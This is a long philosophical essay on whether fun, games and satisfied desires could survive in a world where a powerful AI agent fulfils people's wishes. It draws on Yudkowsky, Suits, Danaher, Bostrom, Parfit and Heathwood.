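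Yudkowsky doesn't think every struggle is valuable. If you had worked for twenty years on a cure for cancer and an alien offered you one for thirty dollars, you should buy it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun you might get from finding the cure yourself. The goal is to be rid of cancer. Once a goal like that is achieved it is finished, so people need activities that are good to pursue as well as good to complete if they are to have something to do for the rest of time.

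His example is a running race. It matters to you that the other runners are real, that you could lose, that you win by running and not by pressing a button marked "Win", and that you are there to experience it. If an agent secretly arranged your victory, you would falsely believe you had won a fair race and feel whatever pleasure that belief brought.

This limits what a desire-fulfilling agent can do. Suppose the nurse is working on a chess problem. If she only wants to know the answer, the agent can tell her. If she wants to work it out herself, telling her will frustrate that desire, however capable the agent is. She can still have fun if the agent keeps quiet, so fun still makes sense even when the agent could solve the problem instantly.

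But while she is thinking, she wants the solution and doesn't have it, so she is not at saturation. An agent that insisted on saturation would have to give her the answer immediately or stop her from wanting it, and either would end the fun. It wouldn't have to end her pleasure in a hot bath, because she can want the warmth and have it at the same time.

### Flutes, lions and superior minds

Yudkowsky would also like people to do more for themselves. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows, wove their own baskets and whittled their own flutes, whereas we rely on tools that we don't understand and couldn't make. According to a summary of *Living By Your Own Strength*, today's civilisation depends critically on specialisation, but people with power to spare could use it to gain new strengths of their own. A commenter replied that prehistoric people also divided up their work, so it isn't clear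 that they lived by their own strength. This weakens the appeal to history, but people might still enjoy making things themselves.

Even a strong and skilful person may feel unnecessary next to a superintelligence. *Amputation of Destiny* makes this case using the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its people are healthy and beautiful, live for about four hundred years, and have glands that release pleasant drugs on command. If they want something, they ask one of the Minds, the superintelligent machines that run their ships and cities, to help them get it. Banks writes that the only desire the Culture can't satisfy from within itself is "the urge not to feel useless". It deals with this urge by doing good works among less advanced civilisations.

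Yudkowsky thinks the good works are a poor solution. The Minds could do them better and faster, and the supply of people to rescue would eventually run out. He compares the Culture's citizens to the four children in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Aslan, a godlike lion, musters the army before the children arrive and then defeats the witch, so they contribute little even though they are supposed to be the heroes.

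His remedy is to keep superintelligences out of the part of life where humans are trying to achieve things, or to create people who don't mind being unnecessary. A powerful AI could exist without being conscious or taking the main role in anyone's life. Humans could then grow more intelligent at their own pace, and eventually become something like Minds themselves.

One reader saw a problem with the pace, because somebody among six billion people will want to become a Mind immediately, and everyone else will then have to live alongside one. The agent would have to hold that person back for the sake of the others, which the reader thought was an odd moral position.

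Yudkowsky is probably right that most people would hate to be spectators in their own lives, but the mere presence of a superior mind doesn't make them spectators. Children have a lot of fun around adults who can do nearly everything better than they can. Chess players enjoy chess although any of them could look up a computer's stronger move. But a parent who takes the crayon and finishes a child's drawing spoils it. If this comparison is right, how often the agent steps in matters more than how capable it is.

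### Whose idea of fun?

Robin Hanson, an economist who blogged alongside Yudkowsky, asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. Hanson said that quite a few people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. When they want something new, such as a new car every year, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn anything from it.

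One answer is that Hanson overlooked the details of these people's lives. They might live the same sort of life every year, but they would hate to eat the same dinner every night or see the same film on every trip to the cinema. That is true, but it supports a need for variety, not for novelty in Yudkowsky's sense, because most dinners don't teach anybody much.

Another reader contrasted people who happily play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times with people who must have the latest Final Fantasy, a long series of story-based games. Somebody replied that the Mario Kart players might be noticing finer details each time, or enjoying the company of their friends, which always varies a little. If every enjoyable repetition must contain a hidden lesson, we need a way to detect the lesson other than by the enjoyment. The relief view has a similar problem with lime blossom. In Mario Kart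 we can check whether players improve, because someone who is still learning should eventually get faster. Somebody who plays alone every evening, loves it, and hasn't improved in five years would be a good counterexample, and such people don't seem rare.

Alicorn (2012), in *Local Ordinances of Fun*, explained why many of Yudkowsky's laws of fun wouldn't suit her. She might want to play the flute now and save whittling one for her seventeenth century of life. She plans to try making her own butter eventually, but for now she is glad she doesn't have to make it to cook scrambled eggs. She also thinks Yudkowsky's emphasis on doing things for yourself leaves out what people do for each other. Hunter-gatherers, for example, listened to music that others played and carried things in baskets that others had woven.

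Her only response to Yudkowsky's law that the future should hold pleasant surprises was a scream. She agreed with a reader who worked out that she likes expected blueberries better than unexpected ones, though she likes either better than none. Yudkowsky had compared a world where everyone knows what new abilities come with age to one where the old refuse to tell the young, and thought the second seemed more alive. Another of her readers preferred the first, because real life has enough surprises without adding artificial ones.

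Her most general objection is that if an agent could get her out of a difficulty but won't, she is stuck because somebody decided it would be good for her, and she would resent that as she resented pointless schoolwork. Yudkowsky has the opposite worry, that a challenge feels less real when there is an easy way around it, even if you never use it. A commenter on *Complex Novelty* combined the two, arguing that if people could copy an insight straight into their brains, copying it would involve no real effort and working it out slowly would bring no real victory.

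This dilemma is too simple, because an easy alternative clearly doesn't ruin every challenge. People climb mountains that have a railway to the top, and do crosswords with the answers printed on another page. Easy alternatives may still ruin some challenges, and people probably differ in how much they mind them. Alicorn's objection is therefore strong against an agent that withholds its help from everybody, but it has little force if the agent gives her the flute and lets people who enjoy whittling make their own.

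Vladimir Nesov replied that she had misread the purpose of the laws. Yudkowsky wrote them to point out mistakes that people make when they imagine a utopia. Nesov thought that any short list of rules for an AI to enforce would go wrong much as she described, and that the AI should instead have a method for working out what the rules should be. That answers the charge that fun theory would impose one man's taste on everyone, but the method still has to be found. Asking people what they want wouldn't be enough, because if the agent had asked the nurse on the day she stopped working, she might well have told it to take care of everything.

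## What is left to do when nothing needs doing

If the agent takes the nurse at her word and then does the same for everybody else, nobody has to work, cook or run a government. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that people in such a world would spend their time playing games. The book is a dialogue whose hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ants work.

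### What makes something a game

Ludwig Wittgenstein used games as his chief example of things that share a name but no common feature, and Suits set out to prove him wrong. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, explains the resulting definition. The runners in a 400-metre race are trying to reach a certain point on the track before anyone else, an aim we can describe without mentioning the rules of running. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game. The constitutive rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as cutting across the infield. The lusory attitude is the runners' acceptance of those rules just so they can have a race.

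Suits also defined playing a game more briefly, as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He remarks, in a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reprints, that adding such obstacles to anything but a game would seem decidedly irrational.

Suits's definition would fail without the lusory attitude. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that a war fought under humanitarian law would count as a game, because the law forbids efficient methods such as torture. Yorke thinks Suits may have to accept this, but Suits doesn't have to. Soldiers who refuse to torture prisoners presumably refuse because torture is wrong, not because they want to have that kind of war. Suits says something similar about a runner who would rather lose than kill a child. The race is a game because she refuses to cut across the infield, not because of her scruple about killing.

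The definition doesn't include enjoyment. Someone can play a whole chess match in good faith and hate every minute. So even if games would survive in utopia, we can't yet conclude that fun would.

### Why Suits thought only games would remain

Suits imagines machines that respond to people's thoughts by supplying yachts and mansions. Farming disappears, and so do government and science, because people have no quarrels to settle and nothing left to learn. Suits thinks art would disappear too, and concludes that game playing is the only occupation left.

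Even ordinary work would turn into a game. A carpenter who wants a house only has to think of one, and the machines will make it. If he picks up a hammer anyway, his goal is the house and his rule is not to use the machines. He follows that rule only because he wants to build. Yorke calls this a game by default, as opposed to a game by design, such as chess.

The conclusion is too strong, because two friends chatting in a garden aren't trying to overcome anything. Suits gives the example of Aristotle contemplating the Unmoved Mover, the first cause in his philosophy, as something a person might do for its own sake without playing. The philosopher Shelly Kagan doubts that games would be enough to make life in utopia worth living, and Thomas Hurka, who admires Suits's definition of games, claims only that playing them is one good among many. The argument does support the weaker claim that once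 nothing needs doing, anything *difficult* people do will be a game, because they could always have avoided the difficulty.

That is enough for fun to make sense. Like the nurse with the chess problem, the carpenter has to wait for the result, because the agent can't give him a house that he built himself. The friends in the garden don't have to wait for anything, so pleasure is in less danger than fun.

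### The carpenter who wants his work to be real

Suits worried that people might not accept this life. In Vossen's (2020) reading of the dialogue, they would find it empty unless they believed they were doing something useful, so they would have to choose between oblivion and delusion. The carpenter would want to think somebody needed the house. Suits even wondered whether this has already happened, so that a carpenter hammering on a roof today is making a move in an ancient game whose rules he has forgotten.

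An unpublished story of his, which Yorke describes, turns this into a history of the world. People in a golden age are extremely bored, so they invent rules that make things hard to get. Their descendants forget that anyone chose the rules and come to believe that scarcity is just how things are. Through hard work they eventually abolish it, and then they are as bored as their ancestors were.

Suits predicted that the change would lead some people to kill themselves and "ludic Luddites" to try to hold back labour-saving machines. He proposed easing the rest in with "occupational methadone", which meant letting them act out their old jobs.

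Yorke thinks Suits is describing two groups, the people who live through the change and those who live long after it. He compares the first group to people who have just retired. Some of them flourish, while others do badly because they had put so much of themselves into their jobs. This seems right, and it makes the worry psychological rather than conceptual. Yorke also doubts that boredom alone would drive people to suicide. Drawing on the philosopher Lars Svendsen, he distinguishes three kinds of boredom: being stuck on a train, being tired of getting what you want, and finding the whole world empty. He adds a fourth, contented kind that is close to tranquillity.

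Suits's remedy has a problem, because he held that nobody who has to play is really playing a game. If people must play to keep despair away, the obstacles are no longer unnecessary. But people can need an activity but do it for another reason. A woman who joins a tennis club on her doctor's advice may, by spring, be playing because she enjoys it. Games could protect people from despair in the same way, as long as most of them played for other reasons.

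Yorke also objects that nobody can say what the games would be. He rules out noughts and crosses because it has a known solution, snakes and ladders because it is pure chance, and chess because people would have endless time to study it. He rules out boxing too, because it causes irreparable harm, and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, because players have to lie.

The philosopher John Danaher answers most of these objections on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). A society with perfect medicine could heal injured boxers, and bluffing in Diplomacy isn't lying, because no player expects the truth. A game can entertain you until it bores you, and then you can play another. Danaher adds that a machine's solution to a game may be beyond human understanding. Computers can already play draughts perfectly, but the game is still hard for people.

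Danaher's last reply works only if people don't know too much. Suits says that his utopians have acquired all knowledge, and Yorke points out that someone who knew how every game would end couldn't really play one. Suits answers a similar worry about telepathy by saying that players could agree not to read each other's minds. But it is hard to see how anyone could agree not to know something they already know. Fun can therefore survive if an agent gives people unlimited power, as long as it doesn't also give them unlimited knowledge.

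### Danaher's case for withdrawing

Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) applies Suits's idea to a much nearer future. Danaher thinks employment is bad for most people and getting worse, so he would like machines to take it over. But machines good enough to do this would probably also take over work that people find deeply meaningful, such as scientific discovery and relieving suffering. He proposes leaving this work to the machines and withdrawing into friendship, family life and games.

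Danaher adds to Suits's definition that a game must be trivial, meaning it serves no larger purpose. The skills and friendships people develop by playing can still be real. His best argument for a life of games is about craft. A blacksmith who forges a sword today makes something nobody needs, and would probably make it better without having to worry about selling it. Danaher borrows Alasdair MacIntyre's idea that virtues make sense only within particular activities, so you can be a courageous soldier or a courageous footballer but not just courageous. He excludes wicked activities because a torturer isn't living well, even if he is honest.

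Danaher makes two further arguments, which are weaker. Hannah Arendt ranked spontaneous action among other people above making things, and making things above the labour of staying alive. Danaher thinks games would leave more room for the higher kinds of activity, but admits that this will persuade only those who accept her ranking. He also defends idleness as a form of freedom, because idle people don't have to please an employer. That is a good reason to want to stop work, but it doesn't show that games are worth playing afterwards.

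Many people would still feel they had lost something by leaving the cure for cancer to a machine. Danaher replies that they may have no right to insist on helping. If self-driving cars were much safer than human drivers, it would be wrong to insist on driving, and the same could become true of medicine. He is right, but people can have a duty to give up this work and still be worse off without it.

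The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Work, Play, Reality* disputes the claim that the main value of games lies in achievement rather than in play itself. If the objection is right, games are a poor substitute for the achievements of work. But the objection doesn't count against fun, since children on a beach have plenty of it without achieving much.

### When even exercise is unnecessary

Nick Bostrom, best known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI in *Superintelligence*, asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what would happen if everything went well. He describes a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort and human nature can be changed at will.

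The philosopher Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, people have lost only their jobs. Bostrom thinks a good culture of leisure could deal with this. A *Book review* on the forum GreaterWrong mentions his examples of retired people and children, whom nobody regards as failures for not having a job.

Deep redundancy also affects what people do in their free time. Suppose the nurse takes up running to get fit and starts evening classes in Italian. In Bostrom's world, tiny robots could condition her muscles while she slept, and an AI could edit her brain so that she woke up speaking Italian. She can still run and learn verbs, but she no longer needs to do either to get fit or speak the language, so both have become games by default.

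The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility: pleasure, rich experience, activities people value for their own sake, artificial purposes, and social and cultural ties.

Pleasure is the easiest to secure, since people wouldn't need a purpose to feel it if wireheading worked. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, treats safe wireheading as the worst case, because people who could find nothing else to do could at least live in bliss. The bliss could vary. You could walk through a wood at sunrise feeling the joy you felt at the birth of your first child, then feel something quite different in the afternoon.

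Rich experience includes enjoying art, natural beauty and scientific truths that others have already discovered. An agent could improve a person's mind until they got as much out of a novel as the best critic alive.

Some activities, such as Bostrom's example of drinking tea, are worth doing for their own sake even though they aren't especially deep. The 162,330th cup, on your 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one you drank a century earlier, and "you can always put another kettle on". The number seems to allude to Peer's 162,329 table legs. But tea is pleasant rather than fun, so the example supports only the claim that pleasure would still make sense.

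People could still have fun by pursuing artificial purposes. An AI could design challenges that stretched their improved abilities, or they could climb Everest the hard way. Bostrom also suggests ways to make such a climb matter to someone else. For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless another reached the summit, and could even have their brain altered to guarantee the sadness. Alexander finds this idea gimmicky.

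Social and cultural ties offer a better source of things to do, because people can want a particular person to do something, and the agent can't fulfil that wish alone. If your sister wants you at her wedding, a robot can't go in your place. A grandmother may have wanted her own descendants to remember her, and a religious person can't send a machine to fast for them on Yom Kippur. A post-instrumental world would therefore still contain a few things that needed doing, as long as people went on wanting them from one another.

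Alexander doubts that sport and religion would work as well as Bostrom hopes. He thinks weightlifting would lose its excitement if a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift in two years. The prediction would remove the suspense, but many people enjoy getting stronger without hoping to surprise anyone, so it would spoil the contest more than the training.

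Alexander prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, zones where the machines don't operate, so a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. The zones would make a challenge real for people who can't enjoy it with a rescuer standing by. But he notes that a dying climber might shout that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved, and somebody would have had to decide in advance whether the agent should rescue her.

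### Being bored and living a boring life

Bostrom also distinguishes feeling bored from living a life that is objectively boring. Boredom is a state of mind, so a powerful enough agent could remove it by changing the brain, as Peer did. Whether a life is objectively boring depends on what it contains, including how much variety and novelty. Peer made himself love table legs, but that didn't make his days more varied. Similarly, a drug might stop someone feeling lonely without giving them any friends.

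Changing someone's brain could still make their life more interesting indirectly. If an agent gave Peer a better ear for music and he went back to writing operas, the operas would make his life more interesting. Merely removing his boredom with table legs wouldn't have the same effect.

The objective standard is hard to define, however. If it measured only how much was new to you, life would be most interesting in infancy, and Bostrom jokes that his lectures can't compete with the toy xylophone you got when you turned one. He thinks adults' greater ability to understand makes up for the lost novelty. In the GreaterWrong *Book review*, the reviewer admits that these chapters mostly convinced him that he was confused about which kind of interestingness he valued.

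Alexander also reports Bostrom's suggestion that people who ran out of art could adjust their criteria slightly and learn to appreciate finer distinctions. This would make their lives more interesting if the distinctions were there all along, but if people were just lowering their standards, they would be doing what Peer did.

Bostrom thinks a life with no room for further growth could still be varied. He compares it to a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns from the same few rules. The patterns would be lovely, but someone who already understood the rules might have little left to learn. Such a life could therefore offer endless pleasure but little fun, and removing the person's boredom wouldn't make it more fun.

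### Does engineered contentment solve anything?

Alexander worries that people in the future *Deep Utopia* describes might feel happy and full of meaning while their feelings were "objectively wrong and contemptible". One reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten proposed engineering future minds never to feel purposeless. Another replied that this described Friedrich Nietzsche's Last Man, a figure of shrunken and comfortable humanity who is happy because he has defined unhappiness away.

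The reply is right about purpose but wrong about pleasure. A man who feels that his work is vital may be mistaken, because whether it is vital depends on more than his feelings. Someone who is enjoying herself can't be mistaken in that way, because her pleasure is real even though what she enjoys may be worthless. If an agent has ended her misery, her relief is real too.

That still leaves the question of how much a lack of purpose matters. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which would be impossible if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom answers that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and develops a theory on which this can be enough for a meaningful life. He also suggests that immense pleasure and beauty might make up for any missing meaning.

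Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these things against each other. To say that pleasure might compensate for a loss of meaning, we need some idea of how much pleasure it would take. He adds that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals, and that the book lacks a proper conclusion summarizing what Bostrom has established. These criticisms are fair, but they apply to Bostrom's judgment that such a life would be good, not to his argument that it could be pleasant.

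A commenter on the GreaterWrong *Book review* thought it implausible that people would stay sad about having no philosophical breakthroughs left to make when they could remove the sadness. Most people may well choose to remove it. But they would have to decide while they were still sad, because afterwards they would be content whether or not they had chosen well.

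## Can every desire be fulfilled at once?

Someone who is sad that there are no discoveries left to make still wants something her agent hasn't given her, so she hasn't reached saturation. No agent, however powerful, could fulfil every desire, because some desires conflict with one another, with other people's desires, or with the agent's help.

### Wanting to be badly off

*The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) describes a man who feels so guilty about his past crimes that he wants to be badly off. He takes a hard, boring and insignificant job, which makes him miserable, as he hoped. An agent could find him a job like that, but being bored involves wanting to be doing something else, so the agent can't give him the life he wants and also fulfil all his other desires.

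This man's desires are at least consistent, because his wish to be badly off is weaker than all his daily frustrations put together. A stronger wish leads to a contradiction. Bradley (2007), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, imagines Epimenides, who has only two desires. He wants an apple, with strength 5, and doesn't get one. He also wants his life to go badly, with strength 10. On a simple desire theory of welfare, we add the strengths of his fulfilled desires and subtract the strengths of the others:

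- If his life is going badly, he has his second wish, so his score is −5 + 10 = +5. His life is therefore going well.
- If his life isn't going badly, he has neither wish, so his score is −5 − 10 = −15. His life is therefore going badly.

Each answer implies the other. A simple hedonist doesn't have this problem, because Epimenides' pleasures and pains add up to the same total whatever he wants that total to be.

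Heathwood replies that similar contradictions arise without any theory of welfare. Suppose a person's only desire is that none of their desires be fulfilled. If this desire is fulfilled, then one of their desires is fulfilled, so it isn't fulfilled. If it isn't fulfilled, none of their desires is, so it is fulfilled. Everyone has to deal with this case, perhaps by denying that anyone could have such a desire, and Heathwood expects the same solution to work for Epimenides.

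Bradley thinks this solution has a drawback. It seems possible to want one's life to go badly, and this desire becomes paradoxical only if we assume the desire theory. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, imagines a self-loathing man in a bar who knows some philosophy. The man says he has no idea which theory of welfare is true, but he wants his welfare to be negative, whatever that involves. It would be hard to deny that he wants this.

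Skow's own solution is to let desires be fulfilled by degrees. Suppose that at any moment the best possible score is +40 and the worst is −40. Epimenides' wish to be badly off is completely fulfilled at −40, completely frustrated at +40, and neither at zero. If W is his score, then:

W = −5 + 10 × (−W ÷ 40)

The answer is W = −4. At that score, his wish to be badly off is one-tenth fulfilled, which adds 1 to the −5 he gets from missing the apple, so he is badly off without contradiction.

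This rescues the desire theory, but it doesn't make saturation possible for Epimenides. If an agent gives him the apple, the −5 becomes +5 and his score becomes +4, so his wish to be badly off is one-tenth frustrated. To fulfil that wish completely, the agent would have to lower his score to −40, which it could do only by frustrating many other desires. A hedonist could avoid this result only by supposing that a person can feel awful without wanting the feeling to stop.

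### Wanting to go on wanting

Few people want to be badly off, but many want to have something left to want. Bradley mentions someone who reads a lot of Epicurus, gets rid of most of her desires, then regrets it and wants some back. An agent could easily help her by restoring her love of opera and then taking her to the opera, which would fulfil both her wish to have that desire back and the desire itself.

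But suppose she misses the longing, so she wants there always to be something she wants and doesn't have. The agent can fulfill this wish by withholding something, so the wish isn't paradoxical. If the agent fulfilled all her other desires, though, it would frustrate this one, so she can never reach saturation.

Most people who say they enjoy striving probably want something less extreme. They want to have a goal, eventually reach it, and then have another. Whether that is compatible with saturation depends on when we count a desire as fulfilled. Skow points out that on the version of the desire theory he starts from, if you want chocolate cake on your next birthday and will get it, your desire is already fulfilled. By this standard, a climber who will reach every summit she wants to reach has no unfulfilled desires, even when she is halfway up. Heathwood counts a desire as fulfilled only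 while the thing wanted is happening, so on his version she spends most of her life with an unfulfilled desire for a summit.

Her days are the same in both versions. An agent could therefore give striving people what Hobbes called felicity, the continual progress from one desire to the next. Whether we call this saturation depends mostly on how we count desires.

### Wanting to do it yourself

The climber also wants to reach the top by climbing. Like the nurse with her chess problem and the carpenter with his house, she wants something the agent would prevent by doing the job for her. The agent can fulfil such desires only by standing back, and even that doesn't always fulfil them.

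Suppose a woman wants to run a marathon in under three hours through her own training, and the fastest she can manage is 3:01. If the agent rebuilds her legs, the time is no longer due to her training. If it shortens the course, she hasn't run a marathon. If it falsely tells her she finished in 2:59, she would be delighted, but her desire would still be unfulfilled. Coaching might have made the difference, if she doesn't mind that kind of help. Otherwise, her own ability limits what the agent can do to fulfill her desire.

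Skow, who uses a similar example, suspects that finishing in three hours and one minute would partly fulfil a desire to finish in three hours, though he can't say how close is close enough. If he is right, people with desires like this can often come near saturation. The agent could bring them nearer by steering them towards goals within their reach, but choosing people's goals for them is already a mild way of reshaping the people themselves.

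### Wanting what other people want

Even if each person's desires are consistent, two people's desires may be inconsistent with each other. In a case Skow credits to a referee, one person (call her Anna) wants only that Boris be well off, and Boris wants only that Anna be badly off. If Boris is well off, Anna has what she wants, so on the simple desire theory she is well off too. But then Boris doesn't have what he wants, so he is badly off. If Boris is badly off, Anna doesn't have what she wants, so she is badly off. But then Boris has what he wants, so he is well off.

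Two people could plausibly have Anna's and Boris's desires, since plenty of people love somebody who wishes them harm. It's much easier to doubt that anyone could want their own life to go badly.

Most conflicts between desires don't involve a paradox. If two families want the same house by the sea, an agent might build a second, identical one. But it can't do anything similar for positional desires, which are desires to stand higher than other people. If Ada, Ben and Cleo each want to be a better violinist than the other two, at most one of them can succeed.

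| Result | Ada's desire | Ben's desire | Cleo's desire | Desires fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Ada alone is best | Fulfilled | Unfulfilled | Unfulfilled | 1 |
| Ben alone is best | Unfulfilled | Fulfilled | Unfulfilled | 1 |
| Cleo alone is best | Unfulfilled | Unfulfilled | Fulfilled | 1 |
| Two or three tie for best | Unfulfilled | Unfulfilled | Unfulfilled | 0 |

If a thousand violinists all wanted to be the best, at least 999 of them would be disappointed, because no more than one can be the best. If the agent doubled everyone's skill, the music would improve but the ranking wouldn't change.

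The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks desires like these would survive the end of scarcity. In *Assistant to the Regional Manager*, Bloom recalls meeting an elderly colleague who had never been promoted to full professor. The promotion would have brought no extra pay or research money, only more committees, which he hated. His eyes were wet when he looked up from his desk. Bloom concludes that in a world without material needs "we might be miserable, but we won't be bored".

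The professor's tears are good evidence that people can want rank without wanting anything else it brings, but they don't show how common this is. Bloom's other examples come largely from his own career and from Star Trek. He also knows a professor who doesn't want the promotion, because she thinks it's a silly honour and would find the committees a nuisance.

Bloom writes that people hunger to exceed others, or at least to match them, and definitely not to fall below them. An agent could satisfy some of these wants for everyone at once, but not all of them. If Ada, Ben and Cleo want only to avoid being the worst, a three-way tie satisfies them all. But if every parent wants to be better than the average parent, no outcome can satisfy them all.

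Bloom suggests that people could soften the conflict by competing at different things. He quotes the writer Will Wilkinson's observation that surfers don't compete with Star Trek fans for status. If Ada cares about the violin, Ben about chess and Cleo about gardening, all three could come first. But this works less well in a large population. A million people who each wanted to be best at something would need a million contests, and winning a contest that nobody else cares about brings little honour.

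### Courtiers, society ladies and the West End

Clara Collier is more worried than Bloom about what people would do to one another. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (2026), Collier argues that jobs let people earn respect by what they do. Without jobs, respect would depend on belonging to a group, and people would spend much of their time policing who belonged and how members behaved.

Her most colourful evidence comes from royal courts. The duc de Saint-Simon lived at Versailles under Louis XIV, with the best plays, music and feasts in Europe, but he spent much of his life in legal disputes over things like whether certain magistrates could wear ceremonial headgear in the presence of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there and to infer their allegiances from their clothes. Catherine the Great was far more intelligent and open-minded than Saint-Simon, but her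 memoirs describe a Russian court equally absorbed in gossip and the pursuit of favour.

However, courts are a poor model of life with a desire-fulfilling agent. Collier admits that the courtiers were born into feudal institutions that had developed over centuries, and that our society would start from a much saner place. The courtiers also still faced scarcity. Royal favour could bring land and lucrative posts, so some of their scheming was for money, and it would be pointless if an agent gave everyone whatever money could buy. This doesn't explain the lawsuits over hats, which seem to come from a pure desire for rank. But memoirs are a biased sample, since people obsessed with rank may be the most likely to write about it at length.

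Collier's better evidence is Susan Ostrander's 1984 study of upper-class women in a Midwestern American city. They had grown up without expecting to take jobs and spent much of their time raising money for operas, hospitals and charities. About a third disliked this work but felt obliged to do it. One influential volunteer said she got her satisfaction from the "illusion of being useful". The women weren't especially ambitious and mostly enjoyed their lives, but they deliberately kept to a very narrow social circle.

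These women's lives suggest that the desire for status can persist after material needs are met, but become fairly mild in people whose position is secure. But these women ranked above other people, and an agent couldn't give everyone that position. They also lived among people who worked, including their own husbands.

Collier finds similar habits in a much poorer group, the working-class Italian Americans whom the sociologist Herbert Gans lived among in Boston's West End in 1957 and 1958. The men took no pride in their jobs and cared about their standing among relatives and childhood friends. Their social life was warm and full of gossip, and a boy might be bullied for doing too well at school. Their example shows that people can police one another thoroughly without a court or a fortune to defend. It is limited evidence about life after scarcity, because they were poor and, as Collier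 notes, those who wanted a different life had already moved out.

Some respect isn't positional, though. Collier describes surveys and interviews in which people with ordinary jobs say they like feeling competent and respected. A waitress can be admired for being good at her job without any other waitress losing admiration. This kind of respect has to come from other people, so an agent couldn't supply it, but people wouldn't have to compete for a fixed amount of it. The conflict would therefore be worst among people who wanted to be respected for outranking someone.

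### Planting wants that are easy to meet

If an agent can't make Ada, Ben and Cleo all the best violinist, it might make them stop caring about the violin and want something easy to provide instead. As with Kate and her red tree, this would look like a success if we only added up fulfilled desires.

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, uses an imaginary drug to show what is wrong with adding up fulfilled desires. He tells you that he is about to improve your life, then makes you addicted to the drug. You wake each morning with a strong desire for an injection, which would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour, but you never have to wait that long. You would mildly prefer not to be addicted.

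Suppose the morning desire has strength 10 and your wish not to be an addict has strength 2. Each day then adds 10 − 2 = 8 to your total, or 80,000 after 10,000 days. Parfit finds it implausible that you have gained anything, and most people will agree.

Parfit shows that it would be a mistake to ignore every desire that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in agony desperately wants it to stop, and she would prefer not to have that desire, because if she didn't mind what she was feeling it wouldn't be agony. If we ignored her desire, we would have to say that the agony wasn't bad for her.

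Parfit answers by counting only global desires, which are about your whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Your preference not to be an addict is global, and you took all those mornings into account in forming it, so your local desire for today's injection doesn't count separately.

Parfit uses the same distinction for a choice between fifty wonderful years and an endless life with a few small pleasures each day. If a wonderful year is worth 100 and a drab one is worth 1, the drab life has the higher total after 5,000 years. He would still prefer the fifty years. An agent that cared only about the total could therefore reach a very high one by keeping people alive for a very long time and granting them trivial wishes.

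Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, defends adding up in both cases. He compares the wonderful life with one that is twice as long and about 95 per cent as good each year. The longer life seems better, and so does a life twice as long again and only slightly less good. If we keep going, we reach the drab life, so he concludes that it must be better than the wonderful one. Each step is persuasive, but the conclusion is hard to believe, so the argument may just show that our judgements about very long lives are inconsistent.

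His reply about the drug is stronger. He points out that a single injection is also a part of your life that you can consider as a whole, so it isn't clear why the desire for it is only local. He also doubts that the case is possible. On the desire theory of pleasure, if you strongly want the injection while it is happening and know that you are having it, you are enjoying it. Your "addiction" would be like craving a cup of coffee every morning and always getting one, which doesn't seem bad.

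Parfit could reply that the injection doesn't appeal to you and that you just feel driven to take it. Heathwood could then say that the desire doesn't count, because he thinks only genuine attraction matters for wellbeing. On his view, an agent couldn't benefit people by planting mere compulsions in them.

It could still instill attractions, and Heathwood describes an extreme case. A billionaire offers you a new life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want to know and a career that doesn't interest you. You will never see your family again. But a pill will gradually make you want all of this and stop missing what you left, and you will end up with far more fulfilled desires than in your present, decent life. Heathwood believes you would be better off, but says he wouldn't consider accepting and doesn't think it irrational to refuse.

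Parfit's global desires, which are about your life as a whole, don't help here because the pill changes those too. Once it has worked, you will prefer your new life. When a person would be glad of whichever option they chose, Parfit favours the one they would be much more glad to have chosen. An agent could therefore pass his test by making you extremely glad of whatever it chose for you.

*The Desire Machine* imagines a device that makes you want everything that actually happens. You would never be frustrated, but you would have no reason to change anything, and you would want every injustice that occurs. Judging the change by the desires you had beforehand would rule out the machine, but the paper objects that it would also rule out ordinary growing up, since a child who wants to be an astronaut would be making a mistake by ever losing interest. The paper instead gives a fulfilled desire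 more weight the more desirable its object is, so what is good for you no longer depends only on what you want.

Others would keep the desire theory but give no credit for new desires. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls this the reactive view, because it says we can benefit people only by satisfying desires they already have. This answers the pill and machine examples. But it implies that Kate gained nothing when she acquired her love of string quartets, which is hard to accept given how much she enjoys them. The value of a new desire seems to depend on whether it leads to something worth having, which a total doesn't measure.

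### Who could have everything they want

For a while, an agent could bring many people to saturation without changing them. The woman enjoying her garden after lunch may already be saturated. Her wants are compatible with one another and don't require anyone else to go without, so a capable agent could give her many more afternoons like this one. It couldn't do the same for the runner who can't break three hours, or for the man who wants to be miserable.

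The agent also couldn't fulfill everyone's desires at once if even two people wanted to be the best at the same thing. It could change what they want so that anyone could have every desire fulfilled, but they would lose the desires they started with. Ada might have preferred to keep wanting to be the best of the three violinists, even if she remained second-best.

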